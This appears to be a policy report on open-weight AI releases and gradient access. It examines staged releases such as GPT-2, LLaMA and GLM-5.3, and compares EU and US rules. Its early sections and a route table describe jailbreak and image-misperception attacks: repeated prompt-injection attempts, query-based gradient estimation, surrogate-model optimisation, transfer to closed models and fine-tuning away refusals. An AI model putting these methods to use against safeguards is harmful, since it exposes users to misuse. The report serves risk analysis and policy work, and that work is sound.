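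### What repeated queries can achieve

An attacker can also have a program send many versions of an attack and keep whichever succeeds. In figures that AI developers reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time, according to Bengio and colleagues. The attacks were prompt injections, inputs meant to make a model ignore its safeguards or instructions. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, then

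1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5

and p would be about 6.7 percent. At that rate, 100 attempts would succeed 99.9 percent of the time. Actual attempts are less independent, because a model that resists ten versions of an attack will often resist the next ten too. The success rate had also been falling slightly over time. Still, someone who can keep trying may not need an especially good attack.

Providers can make repeated attempts harder by watching for them and closing accounts. In the gpt-oss test, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional hacking challenges. They thought this might be practical for an attacker searching public code in private, but would deter one who had to stay unnoticed on a live system. An attacker with a surrogate model can likewise make repeated attempts in private.

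An attacker can also use queries to estimate gradients when an interface returns output probabilities. The simplest method is to change one value of the image at a time and see how the probability of the wanted answer changes. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a full estimate takes about that many queries, and the attacker has to repeat it as the image changes. A search of 500 steps would need about 75 million queries, while someone with the weights gets the same information from 500 gradient computations.

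More efficient methods sample only some directions. If an attacker tested a random hundredth of them, each step would take about 1,500 queries and the whole search about 750,000. The theory that Fawzi and colleagues tested on image classifiers implies that the attacker would then need to make a change about ten times as large to the image to fool the model, and a change of that size would often be visible. Many chat products return only text, which makes the gradient even harder to estimate.

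### Pictures that have to look normal

Gradients are most valuable for misperception attacks. Nobody can work out by hand which faint changes to 150,000 pixel values will make a model mistake a fire engine for geese. Estimating the gradients would take a great many queries to the target company's model. O-Attack avoided those queries by using the gradients of open encoders.

Simpler tricks such as false captions fail when the victim compares the model's answer with a genuine-looking photograph, or when the attacker needs a moderation filter to approve a forbidden image that people can still recognise. In these cases, gradients make attacks practical that would otherwise take far more effort.

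The table compares the main routes. The skill levels are judgements based on the work involved, and the costs exclude the time spent developing a method.

| Route | Access needed | Skill | Cost | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a copy without safeguards that someone else has posted | Altered weights | Low | Computing power to run the model | Victims of whatever the user does with it |
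| Fine-tune away the refusals | Weights | Moderate | As little as tens of dollars, but much more for the largest models | The same victims, including those of anyone who downloads the copy |
| Fine-tune to add dangerous ability | Weights | High, with specialist data | Seven figures in OpenAI's scenario | Potentially large numbers of outsiders |
| Optimize an image against a product's own open model | The same weights as the product | Moderate | Hundreds to thousands of gradient steps | The product's users |
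| Optimize a jailbreak image for a closed model | A surrogate's weights, then queries | High | Many failed searches | Victims of misuse, if the image transfers |
| Alter a picture so that a closed model misreads it | Open encoders | Moderate | About four minutes on a consumer graphics card with O-Attack | People who rely on the answer |
| Write an attack by hand | Queries | Inventiveness more than technical training | A person's time | Victims of misuse, and users of assistants that process the attacker's material |
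| Send many automated variations | Queries | Moderate | Query fees and the risk of losing the account | The same groups as for hand-made attacks |

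## How staged release and current rules treat gradient access

Anyone who can freely run a model's weights can also compute its gradients. A developer who wants to widen access without allowing gradient access has to withhold some of the weights, control the machine that runs them, or delay publication. Two well-known attempts at staged release, GPT-2 in 2019 and LLaMA in 2023, gave outsiders gradient access in the first stage.

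### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and published only the smallest of four versions. The company feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the next two sizes in May and August, and the largest in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers tested how credible readers found GPT-2's text and whether extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

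The delay didn't keep similar models out of circulation. In August, two young researchers from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-weight copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest model, so outsiders had exact gradients for a close relative of the models it was still withholding. In 2019, researchers working on universal triggers used the smallest model's gradients to find strings that triggered harmful output, and the strings also worked on the next size up. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks of today's models. But a developer that publishes a small version first as a precaution may be giving attackers their best surrogate for the large one.

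In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and staged the release by sending the files only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. This kind of restriction works only if every recipient keeps the files private. If each of 1,000 approved researchers had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 percent.

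LLaMA also shows how one release leads to others. Academic groups fine-tuned it into Vicuna and Guanaco, and by July Zou and colleagues had used both to build text attacks that worked on closed chatbots. The leak may not have been necessary for this, since those groups might have obtained LLaMA through Meta's application process. Either way, Meta's checks on applicants didn't cover what attackers could do with models the applicants later published.

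### Partial access between hosting and download

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews three technical methods for giving users more access than a hosted model provides without giving them the full weights. None counts as an open-weight release, because users can't run the whole model independently. The paper treats them as possible intermediate steps towards an open-weight release.

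With split deployment, the user's device runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the others. Suppose the device runs the first part, which turns an image x into a list of numbers h, and the server turns h into an answer. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image is

∂L/∂x = Jᵀ × ∂L/∂h

where J contains the rate at which each number in h changes with each value of the image. The user holds the first part and can calculate its contribution exactly. The missing piece is ∂L/∂h, which depends on the layers on the server.

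If the server only returns answers, the user has to estimate ∂L/∂h from queries, which may be no easier than estimating the whole gradient. For example, an encoder that divides a 224 by 224 picture into 196 patches and describes each with 768 numbers produces 150,528 numbers, the same as the number of colour values in the picture. But if the developer also lets users train the model across the split, the server normally sends ∂L/∂h back to the device, and the user can then compute the exact image gradient without the server's weights.

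Where the model is split matters even more for misperception attacks. O-Attack, the method that fooled most current closed models, used only vision encoders. A developer that puts the encoder on the user's device therefore gives away the part these attacks need, however well it protects the rest. Keeping the encoder on the server and distributing the language part avoids this, but users can then tamper with the language part and attach another encoder, as Lee and colleagues did with a small trained connector.

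Attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers in a split deployment or train substitutes for them, and the paper reports that small hidden portions are easy to reconstruct. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would need to hide. Split deployment is also slow, because a language model has to exchange data with the server for every token. With a delay of 50 milliseconds per exchange, a 500-token answer would take an extra 25 seconds.

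Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which check that they are allowed to run it. These chips can withhold gradients if they run only the developer's inference program, but not if they run any program the user writes. According to the paper, hardware locking is unlikely to be practical for most open-weight developers because it needs specialized hardware and infrastructure that keeps up with constantly changing models.

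Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish an encrypted model and be the only one able to encrypt inputs for it, so users would have to send every picture through the developer's interface. This would hide the weights and intermediate values, and the developer could limit how many inputs it encrypts for each person. But existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. That is enough for the small connector Lee and colleagues trained, but not for the vision encoder or the language model it joined.

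Ordinary interfaces can also leak some gradient information. An attacker can estimate a gradient from the output probabilities of many queries, and can get similar information from a fine-tuning interface that reports the loss on each example a customer submits. Developers can reduce this leakage by rounding the numbers, reporting only averages over many examples, or looking for accounts that submit thousands of nearly identical inputs. These measures slow attackers down and make them easier to detect, but honest researchers also lose precise measurements.

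### What a developer can learn before release

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* is the most detailed recent account of staging by a developer of multimodal open-weight models. The American company published it in July 2026, after releasing two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, with no guarantee that the last step will be publication of the weights. The table lists its stages and what each could reveal about gradient attacks.

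| Stage | What the developer can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for selected defenders | Weaknesses that people can find with queries | What a gradient search would find |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Which abilities users try to add, and how well safeguards hold | The effect of methods the interface doesn't allow, such as merging models |
| White-box access for vetted researchers | How easily optimized inputs break the model, and whether they transfer | What a much larger number of people will find |
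| Monitored public access | Common patterns of misuse | What people will do once nobody is watching |

Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through its product Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending that stage. Its argument is still reasonable, because users can supply their own data and choose their own loss while the company can watch for abuse and withdraw access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that a developer using such an interface to prepare for releasing the weights will usually not want to restrict the training data. Restrictions would hide the misuse that the stage could reveal.

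If a developer announces when the weights will come out, anyone with bad intentions can wait until the monitored stages are over. Even with better monitoring, a lack of misuse during those stages is therefore poor evidence of how people will behave afterwards.

Release also greatly increases the number of people who might find an attack. Suppose one user in 100,000 would find a particular serious attack. The chance that any of 50 testers would find it is 0.05 percent, but about 30 of three million users would. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model had more than three million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The real gap is smaller, because one person can download a model many times and selected testers are far more skilled than the average user. Giving testers gradients narrows it further, since they can search for failures instead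 of finding them by chance.

Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran a range of safety tests, including harmful requests in text, images and audio. Four outside organizations also tested the models. The company then fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and measured their abilities in weapons-related science and hacking. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

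Inkling accepts images, so the company's tests of its fine-tuned versions come closer to the missing test of a multimodal model than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did. But the company gives no scores and doesn't describe using images in those tests. It also doesn't report optimizing images against the model or trying them on closed models. It mentions the text attack by Zou and colleagues as an example of what researchers learned from open weights, but doesn't discuss the attack's transfer to closed chatbots as a downside.

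Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. Zou and colleagues suspected that training on another model's answers makes text attacks transfer better. If so, a developer assessing transfer would want to record which models generated its training data. The models known to have done so for Inkling are open-weight, so attackers already have access to their gradients.

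### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners could use it in controlled environments during two more weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

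Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

A two-week delay leaves little time for outside evaluation. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, completed its assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. If an assessment of GLM-5.3 had begun at the start of the delay and also taken 22 days, it would have finished about a week after the weights came out.

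Z.ai's delay was also a better defense against hacking than it would be against image attacks. A security partner that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it, and the maintainers can fix it before attackers get the model. The defenders against transferred images would be the providers of closed models, who would need the new model's gradients to build test images. An open-weight developer would therefore have to give its competitors white-box access before release, which few companies would do voluntarily. An independent testing organization could instead run the attacks and pass the results to the closed-model providers.

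### How laws and frameworks classify the risk

The main European rules are the EU AI Act and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with part of the Act. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Two proposals deal specifically with open weights: *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI.

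| Text | Open weights | Adversarial testing | Evaluators' access | Gradients | Attacks carried to other developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some exemptions, but not for models with systemic risk | Required for models with systemic risk | The Commission can request access | Not mentioned | No specific duty |
| EU Code of Practice | Delayed publication is one possible safeguard | Required, with more detail | Outside evaluators, with some exceptions | Named as something evaluators may need | No specific duty |
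| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Same basic duties as for closed models | Mainly through developers' published frameworks | Disclosure in California, annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | Main duties don't depend on them | No specific duty |
| Özcan and colleagues | Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety | Recommended | Sandboxes, or downloads for approved researchers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
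| Tse and colleagues | Full, restricted or suspended release, depending on risk | Recommended, including hostile fine-tuning | Full access to weights and internal states | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Only the Code mentions gradients, because evaluators may need them. None of these texts treats the public's ability to compute gradients as a separate consequence of publishing weights.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

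The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, according to a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

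Small open vision encoders fall far below this threshold. If training a large CLIP encoder takes 100,000 chip-hours and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, which is generous for 2022 hardware, the total is 3.6 × 10^23 operations. The run would have to be about 28 times as long to reach 10^25. The kind of encoder that attackers have found most useful for misperception therefore falls outside the Act's strictest rules.

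Article 53, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also exempts developers of free and open-source models from two documentation duties if they publish the weights and certain other information under a suitable licence. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It doesn't specify gradients, images or any particular attack. For a model that reads images, a regulator could reasonably argue that the state of the art includes optimizing images against it, since such attacks have succeeded almost every time on open models.

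The definition of systemic risk covers harm to products built on a model more clearly than harm to a rival's model. The risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and able to spread through the value chain, which includes companies that build on the model but not a closed competitor. The risk to a competitor may also not be specific to those capabilities, because a surrogate's usefulness to attackers may come from how it represents pictures, and a weak model can represent them as usefully as a strong one.

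The Code requires developers to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients and the scores behind a model's output probabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Developers can skip outside evaluation if a model is comparably safe to one that has already passed, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Because gradients are only an example of adequate access, a company could argue that a particular test doesn't need them. The summary also doesn't specify which gradient, so a company could offer the gradient with respect to the weights but withhold the one an image test requires.

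Companies that sign the Code must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also define trigger points for lighter checks during the model's life, and these can depend on who has access to the model and what they can do with it. Moving from a hosted service to downloadable weights would be an obvious trigger point. The Code's examples of safety measures include staged access, such as holding back the weights at first.

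The Code requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks if they have reasonable grounds to think those frameworks no longer work well enough. Such grounds include serious incidents involving "their models or similar models" and safeguards that have become materially less effective. If attacks transferred from a new open model made a closed model much easier to jailbreak, the closed model's provider would have to reassess its framework, but the Code would not require the open model's developer to test for this effect before release.

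This makes some sense, because the closed provider can see attacks on its own model and change its filters. But it puts the burden on people who had no part in the decision to publish, as Seger and colleagues feared, and defenders start work only after an irreversible release.

The Code's security commitment also fails to account for gradients. It requires companies to protect their weights from theft, but exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense for the risk that a thief would misuse the model's abilities. But if the model runs a product with a million users, stealing its weights would also give the thief exact gradients for that product, which a more capable public model wouldn't provide.

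The Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They include requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them. A recall could stop a company from distributing an open-weight model, but people who had already downloaded it could still run it and compute its gradients.

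### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of these assessments, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't guarantee evaluators any particular form of access.

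SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. The definition excludes giving someone a model mainly for evaluation, so a company could let outside testers compute gradients for an unreleased model without triggering the duties that come with deployment. The law also requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but those measures no longer protect the weights once a company publishes them.

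The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the harm from altered pictures. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A transferred jailbreak could in theory contribute to such an incident, but a shopping assistant that recommends the wrong watch could not, nor could most cases in which a model misidentifies a medicine or calls a real photograph fake. Because the law is about catastrophes, compliance with it gives little information about misperception.

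New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law. Faster reporting could help other companies respond if an attack spread between models, provided the first incident was serious enough to report. These reports come after an incident, so they can't inform the original decision to release the model's weights.

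Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An annual audit suits a hosted service, which the developer can keep correcting. An audit several months after an open-weight release can improve the company's procedures for its next release, but the company can't recall the weights it has already published. If a company's framework contains no test that requires gradients, an auditor could also confirm compliance without computing any.

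All three laws focus on a few large companies. They would not cover a university or small start-up that published an encoder, even if attacks built on it fooled every major closed model. Lowering the thresholds to cover such releases would burden thousands of harmless research projects, and the old CLIP encoders would still be available.

### The Centre for Future Generations' tiers

Özcan and colleagues want developers to earn greater openness by showing that a model is safe. They would leave most models open. For powerful models with clear scientific value, they suggest letting only approved researchers download the weights, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with sensitive records. They also suggest sandboxes, where people can experiment with a model but can't copy its weights. If no form of release is safe, they say the developer shouldn't release the model at all.

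The choice between the two restricted options, approved downloads and a sandbox, affects access to gradients. Approved downloads let each researcher compute every gradient, but the weights could leak, as LLaMA's did. A medical database could also leak, but that would harm the people in its records, whereas a leaked model lets anyone carry out new attacks. A sandbox could compute gradients on request without releasing the weights, though Özcan and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. A sandbox that returns only text would be of little use for testing resistance to altered images.

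The proposal calls for government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity to develop numerical thresholds, and sets none itself. Since those thresholds would concern a model's own dangerous abilities, an encoder could qualify for the most open tier even if it is an excellent surrogate.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object to leaving release decisions to each developer. They point out that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's. The objection would apply even more strongly to transfer, because there is no agreed private test for it.

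### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may publish a green-zone model in full if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. A yellow-zone model calls for restricted or staged release, and a red-zone model calls for suspension. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of staging in practice. Z.AI co-wrote the framework and is citing its own conduct, so the example isn't independent evidence that two weeks was enough.

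Under the framework, audits of open-weight models require full access to weights and internal states, because people will be able to modify the published model directly. An auditor with that access can compute gradients with respect to both the weights and the input images. But the recommended tests concern tampering and the dangerous abilities it could bring out.

Its list of misuse risks includes the developer's loss of oversight, easier misuse by well-resourced actors, tampering, and the lack of enforceable labels on AI-generated content. Under accidents, it lists the spread of flaws, including adversarial vulnerabilities, to products that share a base model. This covers image attacks on products built on the released model, but not attacks that transfer from the released model to a separately developed closed one.

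The recommendations for reducing risk don't fill this gap. They include filtering training data, making safeguards harder to remove, adding models that screen inputs and outputs, choosing a release channel, and tracing modified copies. Filtering out hazardous knowledge wouldn't make a vision encoder less useful as a surrogate, and an attacker who only wants gradients has no reason to remove safeguards or publish a modified copy.

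Developers can't see how people use downloaded models, so in their framework Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of comparable closed systems and inferring what people may be doing with open ones. Developers could also use the same records to check whether attacks on a closed model became more successful after a particular open release. Closed providers would have to keep suspicious images and share what they found, and it would still be hard to separate the effect of the new model from that of a better search method.

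Under the framework, developers should also repeat relevant tests when something important changes, including the release mode. These could include a transfer test. Before moving from hosted access to publication, the developer could optimize one set of images on its own model and another on an older open model, then compare how often each set works on several closed models. The developer already has its own model's gradients, so it wouldn't need to give outsiders access to the model. But it would need permission from the closed models' providers, because their terms of use usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards.

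### Pressure for and against new restrictions

US policy on open weights became more contentious in the summer of 2026. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) describes an industry letter, organized by Nvidia, against possible federal limits. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after publication. Anthropic didn't sign, but it also opposed a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* reports that more than 270 organizations had signed by August 3.

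China's government hasn't settled the question either. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for security and "controllability". Webster reads this as a commitment to both aims that leaves the balance between them undecided. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a change in Chinese policy could affect the supply of new surrogate models more than any American state law would.

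Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the US could use cloud providers and hosting platforms such as Hugging Face to enforce a ban on models that fail safety assessments. Ordinary users and businesses would then find those models unattractive, even if copies remained in circulation. The article acknowledges that the ban would be harder to enforce against companies and customers outside US jurisdiction.

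This could work reasonably well for very large models, because most people need a cloud provider to run them. It would do much less against misperception attacks. O-Attack needs only a few small encoders and a consumer graphics card, so an attacker who has already downloaded the files doesn't need a platform or cloud account.
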